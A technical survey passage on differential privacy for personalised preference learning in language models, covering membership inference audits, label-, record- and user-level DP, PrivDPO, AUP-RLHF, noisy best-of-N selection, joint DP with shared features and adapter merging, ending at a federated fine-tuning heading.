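Kandpal and colleagues suggest that companies run user inference attacks on their own models before release. Companies are well placed to do this because they know who took part, can hold back a random group of users for comparison, and can read the exact probabilities that many public services hide. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) compares such an audit to a unit test in software. Failing the audit is a clear warning, but passing it doesn't rule out untried attacks.

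Audits can also check whether a formal safeguard works in practice. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested a PREMIA-style attack on models trained with DPO, using 1,000 training records and 1,000 held-out records. Fine-tuning with differential privacy didn't sufficiently block the attack, but when models were trained on synthetic preferences generated under differential privacy, the attack did about as well as guessing.

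An audit is reliable only if its comparison group resembles the data used in training. Ran and colleagues point out that some earlier evaluations took members (texts used in training) from before a model's cut-off date and non-members from after it. Even a classifier with no access to the model could tell those texts apart. An audit of feedback would have the same flaw if it compared long-standing users with people who had just signed up.

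As with rare traits, a positive result is less likely to be correct when few of the people tested took part. On the Enron emails, Kandpal and colleagues' attack detected 27.9% of the senders in the training data while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If half of the people tested had taken part, about 85% of those flagged would be participants, but if only 1% had, about 5% would be. Even if an attack rarely identifies anyone with confidence, an auditor can still use it to show that a model behaves differently for participants.

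The audit also has to test the same unit that the provider claims to protect. When Kandpal and colleagues trained the Enron model with differential privacy for each email, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.65 at the strongest privacy setting. But the share of participants detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. If half of the 136 senders were in the training data, that is a rise from three people to six, which could be chance. The guarantee covered only single emails, so a provider couldn't have cited it as proof that participants were undetectable.

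## Differential privacy: what is protected and what the noise costs

Differential privacy (DP) limits what anyone can learn about a person from a system's use of their data. It adds randomness so that the system would be almost as likely to release the same result if that person's data were different. A developer can add this noise to the recorded choices, the training updates, or the scores that decide which answer a user sees. Most of the noise averages out when a company has millions of choices to learn from, but it can obscure one person's preferences when only 20 choices describe them.

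### How far a belief can move

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one protected unit, such as one comparison. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. If delta (δ) is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. A positive δ allows rare exceptions but must be tiny. For example, a procedure that publishes each person's record with probability 0.00001 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, but with a million users it would expose about ten of them.

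The definition also limits how much the output can change an observer's beliefs. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* proves that, for a single choice with δ = 0, the odds an observer assigns to one answer having been preferred can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, however they analyse the output. The same reasoning limits membership inference when the protected unit is a whole person.

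| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A 50% belief can rise to | A 10% belief can rise to | Most participants an attack can detect at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 69% | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But at an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, so confidence in the system has to come from testing it.

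*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives two rules for combining private steps. First, anything computed from a private output without returning to the data keeps the same guarantee. A thief who steals a user vector fitted under DP can simulate thousands of choices with it and still learn no more about the protected data than the privacy budget ε allows. Second, budgets add up when a system uses the same data again, so two training passes at ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 2. More refined accounting can give a lower total.

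### One choice, one record or one person

An epsilon value is hard to interpret unless the developer states what data it protects. Label-level DP protects one choice and assumes that the observer already knows the prompt and both answers. Tuple-level DP protects one whole record, including the text. User-level DP protects everything one person contributed. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses user-level label DP, which protects all of a person's choices but none of the text.

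The difference is large for anyone who gives a lot of feedback. If a system protects each choice with ε = 1 and a person makes 50 choices, that person's total privacy budget is ε = 50. In the worst case, the odds on a trait that affects all 50 choices could then change by a factor of e^50, a 22-digit number. The privacy guarantee in the Enron test had this weakness.

NIST describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess claims that a system is differentially private.

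### Whether prompts can count as public

Researchers disagree about whether the text of a comparison needs protection. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, protect only the choice, because developers usually take prompts from public datasets. For the same reason, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* argues that adding noise to hide the text as well reduces accuracy unnecessarily.

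Privacy mechanisms that protect less of the data tend to lose less accuracy. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compared three mechanisms on a model trained with answers from the World Values Survey. Simple mechanisms that protected only the labels gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than one that protected whole records.

Cho and Sun reply that the person at risk may be the user who wrote the prompt. In their example, a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area says they have early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but its details could identify the writer, and both candidate answers repeat the diagnosis. Hiding which answer the engineer preferred would protect only the least sensitive part of the record.

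The two sides want to protect different people. Whether label-level protection is enough for a per-user reward model depends on where the comparisons come from. If every new user gets the same questionnaire, the text reveals nothing about any of them, so label-level protection is enough. If the comparisons come from the person's own chats, the text needs protection too.

Adaptive questionnaires fall in between. PReF selects each new pair of answers according to the person's earlier choices, so the list of pairs a person saw reveals information about those choices, even though every pair comes from a common pool. The developer can avoid this leak by having the phone randomise each choice before the system uses it to select the next pair, so that the list depends only on protected choices.

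### Who has to be trusted

In central DP, the provider collects the original choices and adds noise during training. This protects people from anyone who sees only the trained model, but not from the provider, an insider, or a thief who copies the stored choices. In local DP, each person's device randomises the choices before sending them, so nobody else holds the originals.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what each arrangement costs for a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the same form as a user vector applied to shared features. With n comparisons and d features, label-level privacy adds an error of about

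- (1 / (e^ε − 1)) × √(d/n) under local DP;
- 1/(εn), times a factor that depends on d, under central DP.

The ordinary statistical error also shrinks as 1/√n. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons therefore cuts both this error and the error added by local privacy to a tenth, but cuts the error added by central privacy to a hundredth. With enough data, central privacy adds almost no error, while local privacy always multiplies the amount of data needed. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the model without privacy had the smallest error and the model with local DP had the largest, as expected.

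These formulas assume that all the comparisons reflect one set of weights. The number of comparisons, n, can be in the millions for a pooled model but may be 20 for one person's vector.

### Twenty comparisons under randomised response

The standard way to protect a choice locally is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The device reports the true choice with probability

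p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite choice otherwise. With ε = 1, it flips 27% of choices. Anyone who sees a reported choice knows that it may be false, so the person can plausibly deny it.

Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of answers and has a 70% chance of preferring the shorter one each time. After randomisation, the expected share of recorded choices favouring the shorter answer is 0.27 + 0.46 × 0.70, or about 59%. The developer can reverse the calculation by subtracting 0.27 and dividing by 0.46, but the division also enlarges the chance variation. The resulting estimate of the person's preference is typically off by 24 percentage points, compared with 10 without the noise.

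When a person's choices are close to evenly split, each randomised choice carries (2p − 1)² times as much information as an unaltered one. At ε = 1 this factor is 0.21, so the 20 randomised comparisons carry about as much information as 4 unaltered ones. But the person's total privacy budget is still ε = 20, which is a very weak guarantee.

To keep the person's total privacy budget at 3 over 20 choices, the device can use only 0.15 for each choice, so it flips 46% of them. The reports are then so close to random that all 20 together carry about a tenth as much information as one unaltered comparison. The typical error in the estimated taste for short answers is about 150 percentage points, which is larger than the whole scale.

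Under a fixed total budget, answering more questions makes matters worse:

| Comparisons sharing a total budget of 3 | Budget for each | Choices flipped | Worth in unaltered comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 46% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 49% | 0.04 |

These values assume that the person chooses each kind of answer about equally often. The noise removes a larger share of the information when a preference is strong. If the person prefers the shorter answer 90% of the time, 20 comparisons at ε = 1 give about as much information as 2 comparisons without noise, because the noise hides how consistent the person was.

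A developer who ignores the flips will also underestimate the strength of every preference. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 1.9 meant an 87% chance of picking answer A. With 27% of choices flipped, A appears to be picked only 67% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.7. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss function that corrects this bias at any epsilon, but it can't restore the information lost to the flips.

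Pooling noisy reports from many people can make them useful. If 10,000 people send 20 comparisons each, with a total privacy budget of 3 per person, the 200,000 reports carry about as much information as 1,100 unaltered ones. That could be enough to learn something about the population's preferences, but it provides almost no information about any one member.

### Protecting everything a person contributed

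Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of the pattern in the table. If the number of users stays fixed and each contributes m comparisons, their bound on the error under user-level randomised response grows with √m when m is large. More comparisons provide more data but leave a smaller share of the privacy budget for each one, and the signal in each comparison shrinks faster than the number of comparisons grows.

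Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, trains one reward model for everybody and relies on a trusted provider that holds the original choices.

1. The provider picks a random batch of users and averages the gradients from each user's comparisons. A gradient is the change to the model that a comparison calls for.
2. It checks whether most users' averages lie within a set distance τ of one another, and stops training if they don't.
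3. It removes outliers. A user stays if the average is close to those of at least two thirds of the batch and drops out if it is close to fewer than half. Between these limits, chance decides.
4. It averages the remaining users and adds noise in proportion to τ.

The noise has to hide the largest change one user could make. The usual method limits this change by shortening any user's gradient that exceeds a fixed length. In AUP-RLHF, the remaining users' gradients are all close together, so replacing one user moves the average very little. Averaging over each user's m comparisons also reduces random variation, which lets τ shrink in proportion to 1/√m. The resulting error bound falls as each user provides more comparisons.

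The reduction in noise depends on the privacy budget, ε. For summarisation data with 50 comparisons per user, the noise level was 0.46 at ε = 3, compared with 1.18 for the usual method, and 0.19 at ε = 8, compared with 0.75. At ε = 1 the noise levels were almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.40.

Zhang and colleagues tested the summaries with 1,800 users who each supplied 50 comparisons. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against those of a model without preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the time, so preference training had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF did best, and its win rate on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 39% to 63%. Training with user-level privacy was therefore useful only at the larger budget, which permits the odds to change almost 3,000-fold.

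The method is poorly suited to personalisation because it assumes that everyone shares the same underlying preferences. If users' preferences differed, their averages would lie further apart, which would require a larger τ and more noise. The outlier test would also tend to remove people with unusual tastes, whom a pooled model already serves worst.

Differential privacy conflicts with personalisation more fundamentally when the protected output is the person's own answer. Under user-level DP with ε = 1, two people with opposite tastes must have similar chances of receiving any given answer. If one gets religious framing 73% of the time, the other must get it at least 27% of the time. Later answers would have to share the same privacy budget. Joint differential privacy, the subject of the next section, avoids this conflict by excluding each person's own output from the guarantee.

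### Noise along one direction

PrivDPO, introduced in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protects single choices while training a whole language model. The text of a comparison determines a line through the model's weights, and the training update lies along that line whichever answer the person prefers. A different choice would change only the update's position on the line, so PrivDPO needs to add noise only along it, not to each of the model's billions of weights.

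Suppose the language model gives the chosen answer an 87% chance of winning. Ordinary training would take a step of 0.13 towards that answer. At ε = 1, PrivDPO instead takes a step of 0.71 towards it with probability 0.73, or a step of 1.45 away from it with probability 0.27. The average is still 0.13. If the person had preferred the other answer, the same two steps would have been possible with their probabilities swapped, so an observer who sees the update can't be sure which answer the person chose.

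For a user vector, Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss gives the same two steps up to a constant factor, so the technique can in principle be used for per-user reward models. But each step contains exactly as much information about the choice as randomised response does, so the correction can't make one person's 20 comparisons worth more than the 4 calculated above.

PrivDPO works well because it pools a large dataset. Its main test used Anthropic-HH, about 161,000 dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. At ε = 0.5, the noise makes each recorded choice almost random, but that many choices would still carry about as much information as 9,700 unaltered ones.

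With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of unseen pairs correctly at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, compared with 64.8% without privacy. Larger models lost less accuracy at ε = 0.5, reaching 65.6% with 14 billion parameters and 65.2% with 32 billion. Randomised response reached 55.5% with the largest model, but without correcting for the flipped choices, so this result is little evidence of how PrivDPO would compare with a corrected version.

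PrivDPO's answers were also close to those from ordinary training. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's answers over the ordinary ones 48.7% of the time for the Qwen model, 42.7% for a Llama model and 40.2% for a Pythia model. PrivDPO added almost no training time.

Developers normally warm up a model by training it on the preferred answers alone. That would reveal the choices before the private stage began, so the researchers trained on both answers equally. The stated epsilon assumes that each comparison is used only once. The guarantee covers one choice at a time, and the paper leaves user-level protection to future work. Someone who made 50 of the choices at ε = 0.5 would have a total privacy budget of 25, which is far weaker protection than the ε = 8 at which AUP-RLHF began to produce good summaries.

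### Protecting whole records

Tuple-level protection usually relies on differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each step, DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any that exceed a set length, averages them and adds noise in every direction. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by direct preference optimisation with DP-SGD ranked only 55% of pairs correctly even at ε = 16, compared with 64% without privacy. Training with DP-SGD also took six times as long.

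Cho and Sun argue for adding the noise when training the reward model rather than the language model. A language model's gradients can be extremely large when an answer is improbable, so training has to shorten many of them, which distorts the result. The gradients of a reward model with fixed features are limited in size, because each is the feature difference multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Cho and Sun therefore train only the reward model under DP, then use it to select among answers from an ordinary public model. The selection causes no further privacy loss because it doesn't use the private data again.

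They tested this on 32,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, keeping a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fixed and training only a set of weights on its internal features. This is the same structure as a user vector with shared features, but with one vector for the whole population.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private direct preference optimisation | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
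| Private reward model followed by private tuning | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each method ranked correctly. The private reward model did clearly better, although it ranked answers by reward score while the other methods ranked them by probability. Quadrupling the privacy budget raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so noise was apparently no longer the main obstacle. Cho and Sun attribute the small gain to the fixed features.

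PrivDPO scored higher on the same collection, at 63.6%, but it used a larger model and far more training data, and its training could change all of the model's weights. Its score therefore doesn't measure how much protecting the text reduces performance.

A private reward model can choose only from the answers it is given. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a user asked for a company executive's phone number, and people preferred a refusal. The system returned an invented number when it had two or four candidate answers, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

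Developers can also generate artificial comparisons under DP and train on those. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* uses this approach to protect the prompts, answers and choices. The artificial data can be reused for other models and training methods without using up more of the privacy budget.

### Adding noise when the system answers

A developer can also train the reward model without DP and add noise each time it selects an answer. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, do this for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Their simpler method, PrivBoN, adds random noise to every score before the comparison. The size of the noise is

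2Δ/ε,

where Δ is the most that one individual's data can change any score.

If Δ is 0.1 and ε is 1, the noise has size 0.2. When two candidates' scores differ by 0.4, the system then picks the better one 88% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.1 reduces this to 55%.

This noise can even improve the answers. When a reward model chooses from thousands of candidates, it often picks one that it has overrated, and noise makes this less likely. Jain and colleagues prove that, above a certain epsilon, selection needs at least as much noise for this reason as it needs for privacy, so privacy requires no additional noise. In their example the threshold is about 0.8. However, the threshold depends on how well the language model's candidates cover the best possible answers, which nobody can measure in practice. A second method, PrivITP, avoids this problem by handling overrated answers separately. It rejects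 candidates whose noisy scores are too low and returns the first one it accepts.

The researchers generated 4,096 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem in a set. With the weakest reward model, ordinary selection lowered accuracy by 5.2% relative to the language model alone, while PrivITP raised it by 0.8%. With the reward model that helped most, ordinary selection raised accuracy by 7.6% and PrivITP by 7.5%. Mathematics problems have correct answers, so these results don't show how well noisy selection would follow a person's taste.

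The main drawback is that every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, whereas a reward model trained under DP can score any number of answers without using more. In a test with many questions, Jain and colleagues allowed a total epsilon of 50. Counting only the candidates that the system examined let it answer about three times as many questions before the budget ran out, but an epsilon of 50 gives almost no worst-case guarantee.

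The method also works better for large datasets than for personal ones. In a reward model trained on thousands of people, one individual has little effect on any score, so Δ can be small. In a model fitted to a single person, changing that person's data could reverse every score, and hiding that change would take so much noise that the selection would be close to random. Protecting only one of the person's comparisons would take less noise, but when there are only 15, each still has a large influence on the vector.

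### Inferences that DP does not prevent

Differential privacy limits how much more an observer can learn because a person's data were used, but not what the observer could have concluded without that data. The link between choices and a trait such as religion comes from other people's data. An observer who sees someone's choice elsewhere can therefore still infer the trait, even if that person has never used the system.

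An attacker can often guess a protected choice from what most people prefer. If 95% of people prefer the first of two answers, guessing that a particular person did so will be right 95% of the time. Under label-level DP with ε = 0.1, access to the trained model can raise the attacker's confidence only to about 95.5%, so the guarantee holds even though the guess is nearly certain. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) proves that label-level DP can't guarantee protection against these attacks, however small ε is. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) recommends label-only privacy mainly for outcomes that are not evident from the rest of the record. These include choices that express an unusual taste, but not choices between a good answer and a plainly bad one.

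A fair test of leakage therefore has to subtract what an attacker could guess anyway. The PrivDPO paper measured how much preference training improved an attacker's guesses about the training comparisons, then subtracted the improvement on comparisons the model had never seen. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets with ordinary direct preference optimisation, and below 1 point on all three with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5.

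Protecting individuals also leaves facts about groups exposed. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* describes the privacy risk that an attacker could infer a region's distribution of preferences from a model tuned on the region's average survey answers. Differential privacy for each respondent doesn't remove this risk, because one respondent hardly affects the average. A government could still find out which regions held unwelcome views.

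The guarantee also does not cover information that reaches an observer by another route. The language model may have learned facts about a person before the private training began, and someone who shares the person's phone can still read the personalised answers.

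## Joint differential privacy: shared features made private, personal weights left exact

Joint differential privacy resolves the conflict between user-level DP and personalisation by limiting only what others can learn about each person and leaving that person's own model out of the guarantee.

*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced joint differential privacy for systems that advise many people, such as a service that recommends a route to every driver. A useful route reveals where the driver is going, but only that driver sees it. The destination stays private from the other drivers if their routes reveal almost nothing about it.

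### The definition and the billboard model

Suppose a procedure M gives every person a separate output, such as a user vector. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in person i's data, and let M₋ᵢ stand for the outputs that go to everybody except person i. M satisfies (ε, δ)-joint DP if, for every person i, every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

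The subscript is the only change from ordinary DP. Person i's own output can depend on their data in any way.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* that people who each train a model alone satisfy this definition with ε = 0, because no information passes between them. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it produces better models than training alone.

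The usual way to cooperate is the billboard model, from *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013). A server runs an ordinary DP procedure on everyone's data and publishes the result, as if on a billboard. Each person then privately combines it with their own data. In a personalised reward model, the server would publish the shared features, and each person would fit their own user vector to them without noise.

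A short proof shows that this satisfies joint DP. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) calls the result the billboard lemma.

1. Let S be the published result. Person j's output depends only on S and on person j's own data.
2. Change person i's data and leave everyone else's alone. The other people's outputs can now change only if S changes.
3. For any set E of outputs to the others, let E* be the set of published results that would lead to an outcome in E. E* depends only on the others' data, so it is the same before and after the change.
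4. The probability that the others' outputs fall in E is therefore the probability that S falls in E*. Ordinary DP already limits how much that probability can change, by exactly the factor e^ε and the allowance δ in the definition.

Some problems can't be solved well even under joint DP. *Private Matchings and Allocations* proves that no jointly private algorithm can always come close to the best allocation when only a few copies of each good exist. Someone who fails to get a scarce item learns that other people wanted it. User vectors don't involve this kind of competition, since fitting one person's vector exactly doesn't make anyone else's fit worse.

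### Learning the shared features

*Differentially Private Model Personalization* (Jain, Rush and colleagues, 2021) applied joint DP to groups of people whose prediction problems share some structure. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) introduced Private FedRep, an algorithm for the same setting that keeps the data on people's devices. Each example x is a list of d numbers. A shared matrix U turns x into k features, and person i's vector vᵢ weights those features to make a prediction.

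1. Each device sets aside half of its examples for the final fit.
2. The server sends the current U to all devices.
3. Each device draws two fresh batches from its other examples. It fits a provisional user vector to one batch, uses the other to calculate a gradient (the change to U that its data call for), and sends the gradient to the server.
4. The server shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length ψ, averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates U.
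5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, the server publishes the final U. Each device fits its user vector to the examples it set aside and keeps the vector to itself.

The noise in each round has a standard deviation proportional to ψ√(T log(1/δ)) / (nε), where n is the number of users. The limit ψ keeps each person's influence on the average small, however many examples they have, so the guarantee covers everything they contributed. Separate batches keep the gradients small, which allows a lower ψ and less noise. A similar private step produces the starting version of U.

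### Users, examples and dimensions

Snedeker and colleagues compare the result with the best possible shared features and user vectors. If each person has m examples, the extra squared error is at most about

d²k / (n²ε²) + d / (nm) + k / m,

leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on how much people's preferences vary. The first term is the cost of privacy, the second comes from learning the shared features from limited data, and the third comes from fitting one person's vector.

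Suppose a language model represents each answer as 2,000 numbers, the system learns five shared features, each person supplies 50 examples, and ε = 1.

| Users | Privacy | Learning the features | Fitting one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 200,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The table omits some factors, so it shows only how the terms grow and shrink. The proof also assumes at least on the order of dk users, here 10,000, so it doesn't cover the top row. With ten times as many users, the privacy term falls by a factor of 100, while the personal term doesn't change. A large provider could therefore make the privacy term tiny, and each user's accuracy would then depend mainly on how many examples they supplied.

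The personal term doesn't contain ε, so all of a person's set-aside examples keep their full value. Under randomised response, by contrast, 20 comparisons at ε = 1 carried about as much information as four unaltered ones. Someone who joins after the server has published U can use all their examples for their own vector. They send nothing to the server, so their data can't affect anyone else's model.

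Rare preferences are much harder to learn privately. The bound requires user vectors that cover every direction in feature space, which is essentially Kang's condition for learning shared features efficiently. Its privacy and feature-learning terms grow when few people care about a direction. Suppose 1% of users give religious framing a weight of 1 and everyone else gives it 0. The average squared weight is then 0.01, and both terms are at least 10,000 times as large as they would be if everyone gave it a weight of 1 or −1. At least 100 times as many users would be needed to bring the privacy term back down.

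This is an upper limit on the error, so a real system might do better. But DP is designed to hide anything that only a few people's data reveal, which can include a feature only they need. Those people could fit their vectors exactly and still get poor predictions, because the published features couldn't express their preferences.

Private FedRep's privacy term is smaller than that of Jain and colleagues' algorithm by a factor of about dk when no direction varies much more than the others. In the example, that factor is 10,000, so matching Private FedRep's privacy error under the older bound would take about 100 times as many users.

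### Joint DP, full DP and training alone

Huang and colleagues compared the three approaches on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They divided 10,000 training images equally among 4 to 512 owners, each with images from at most eight of the ten classes. Under joint DP, each owner trained its own copy of one of the network's two parallel final layers without noise, and the owners jointly trained the rest of the network with noise. Under full DP, they jointly trained every layer with noise.

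| Images | Owners | Images per owner | Alone | Full DP, ε = 1 | Joint DP, ε = 1 | Together without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 2,500 | 94.5% | 44.4% | 46.6% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 64 | 156 | 92.1% | 69.8% | 76.5% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 128 | 78 | 86.4% | 80.8% | 81.7% | 93.8% |
| MNIST | 256 | 39 | 76.8% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 512 | 20 | 72.4% | 60.2% | 74.2% | 93.3% |
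| FashionMNIST | 128 | 78 | 75.1% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 76.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 256 | 39 | 64.9% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 80.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 512 | 20 | 63.6% | 64.8% | 66.7% | 82.4% |

Joint DP was more accurate than full DP in 11 of the 12 settings that Huang and colleagues tested, although some of the differences were small. It was more accurate than each owner training alone only when there were 256 or 512 owners, and then by just 2 to 4 percentage points. On MNIST with 512 owners, the gain was well within the variation between runs. Noise still greatly reduced accuracy in those settings, where training together without DP was 11 to 19 points more accurate than joint DP. The number of owners and the number of images per owner changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

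The guarantee in these tests also covered only one image at a time. With about 20 images per owner, protection for everything an owner contributed could be as weak as ε = 20. A per-user reward model needs a guarantee that covers all of a user's data, which would take more noise.

Accuracy also depended on which layers were personal. In one setting, it was 78.4% when each owner had their own final layer and 74.0% when the owners shared every layer. It fell to 18.6% when each owner had their own versions of both early layers, because the later shared layers received very different inputs from each owner. In a reward model, the user vector comes after the shared features, like the personal final layer in the setup that reached 78.4%.

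A developer can also choose how much of the model to personalise. In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave each person the weights w + θᵢ, where w is shared by everyone and θᵢ is personal, and added noise only to the updates to w. A setting α controls how fast w learns relative to θᵢ, so everyone trains alone when α = 0 and uses the same model when α is very large.

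In one test, the models predicted the topic tags of questions by 500 Stack Overflow users, each with 300 to 500 training examples. A moderate α worked best without noise, but a small α worked best at reasonable levels of privacy, because the personal weights could make up for the noise in the common ones. At the same level of privacy, choosing α to suit the noise gave better accuracy than using only common or only personal weights.

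The benefit was smaller for handwritten digits from 1,000 people with about 100 training images each. People's digits have a lot in common, so training alone did poorly. It did even worse when the shared part was a neural network, because someone training alone had to use random, untrained features. Learning good shared features therefore involves some loss of privacy, even when the personal weights are exact.

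For people with identical preferences, Bietti and colleagues estimate that training on each person's data alone becomes better once the number of examples per person exceeds a threshold proportional to N²ε²/d, where N is the number of users and d the number of common weights. In a simulation with 1,000 users who differed in only 5 of 100 weights, training on each person's data alone became best under heavy noise after about 2,000 examples per person. A chatbot user with 20 comparisons would probably still need the shared features.

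### From regression to reward models

The scheme fits reward models with user vectors closely. Let x be the difference between a language model's internal numbers for two answers, and let the person's choice be the label. Then U turns x into differences in the shared features, and vᵢ is the user vector. But researchers have tested the parts separately:

| Part of the scheme | Evidence |
|---|---|
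| Fitting a user vector to frozen features | Tested on language-model answers by Bose, Shenfeld, Barreto and their colleagues, without DP |
| Training a reward model under DP | Tested on language models by Cho and Sun for single records and by Zhang and colleagues for all of a person's choices, with one reward model for everybody |
| Learning shared features under joint DP | Proved for linear models, and tested on images with a neural network |
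| Learning a reward model's shared features under joint DP | Inferred from the other three |

Private FedRep's privacy guarantee would carry over to reward models, because its proof relies only on the limit on each gradient and the added noise. It therefore applies to gradients from either squared error or the Bradley-Terry loss. The accuracy bound doesn't carry over because it assumes squared error, and Snedeker and colleagues describe extending it to logistic loss as an open problem. Liu and colleagues analysed personalised comparisons with a shared matrix and separate weights for each user, but without privacy noise.

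Snedeker and colleagues also prove an error bound for yes-or-no labels, which covers choices between two answers. The privacy error in this bound is proportional to k/(nε) and doesn't depend on d. The method compresses the examples with a random projection, scores a list of candidate feature matrices, and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The result shows that accurate private features are possible, but the method isn't practical because the list grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

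### Colluding users, the provider and published answers

Joint DP protects a person even if all the other users pool their comparisons, user vectors and personalised answers. When δ = 0, the odds they assign to anything about that person can change by a factor of at most e^ε. The same bound holds against an attacker who opens thousands of accounts.

A provider that fits and stores the user vectors on its own servers has an exact copy of every one, and so does anyone who steals the database. The service would still satisfy joint DP, because the definition covers only what the other users receive. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise joint DP with ε = 1 while holding a detailed preference profile of every customer.

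Keeping the vectors on people's devices doesn't fully solve this. In Private FedRep, the server receives each person's gradient before adding noise. Each of the gradient's d rows is a multiple of the person's provisional vector. If the vector is (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), one row might be (0.08, −0.02, 0.15) and another (−0.16, 0.04, −0.3). Anyone who sees the gradient can work out the relative sizes of the person's weights, though not their overall scale or sign. The Bradley-Terry loss gives gradients of the same form. Hiding the vector from the server would require adding noise on the device or using secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of many people's updates.

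The guarantee also stops protecting a person who makes their own output public, as Kearns and colleagues note. Someone who posts 50 personalised answers online gives readers 50 clues about their user vector, and the privacy budget doesn't limit how much those reveal. The same applies when an assistant writes to third parties on the person's behalf. Other users stay protected, because their guarantees already cover the case where this person shares everything they received.

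### Merging adapters with a similarity penalty

Some systems personalise a model with other people's adapters and without any formal guarantee. Kim, Shin and Kim (2025), in *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, introduced one called PriME. It starts with adapters from people who have agreed to share them, picks the few whose owners' histories most resemble the new user's, and adds them together with different weights. An evolutionary algorithm tries many sets of weights and looks for the highest value of

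accuracy on the new user's history − α × average similarity to the contributors,

where similarity measures how closely the merged model's predictions match those of each contributor's adapter, and α here sets the strength of the penalty.

PriME works on language models. On a film-tagging test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 52.7% accuracy with PriME, compared with 34.8% without personalisation and 36.3% with an earlier merging method. Raising α from 0 to 5 lowered accuracy by about 3% and average similarity by 12%. The share of predictions that matched those of the most similar contributor fell from 58.5% to 52.0%.

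A lower similarity score doesn't limit what someone can infer about a contributor. PriME adds no noise, so replacing one contributor's adapter could completely change the merged adapter. The score is also an average over the new user's history, which may not cover the subjects where a contributor's preferences are sensitive. Low similarity can also reveal preferences. If a model chose between two tags and always avoided the one a contributor preferred, its similarity would be zero, but anyone who knew this could work out all of the contributor's choices.

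The weakness is clearest when PriME uses only one contributor's adapter, which was enough to beat the earlier method on the film tags. The new user then receives that contributor's weights multiplied by a constant. Anyone with the file could run the adapter attacks described earlier, and would at most have to correct for the scale.

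## Federated fine-tuning: keeping data local while sharing updates

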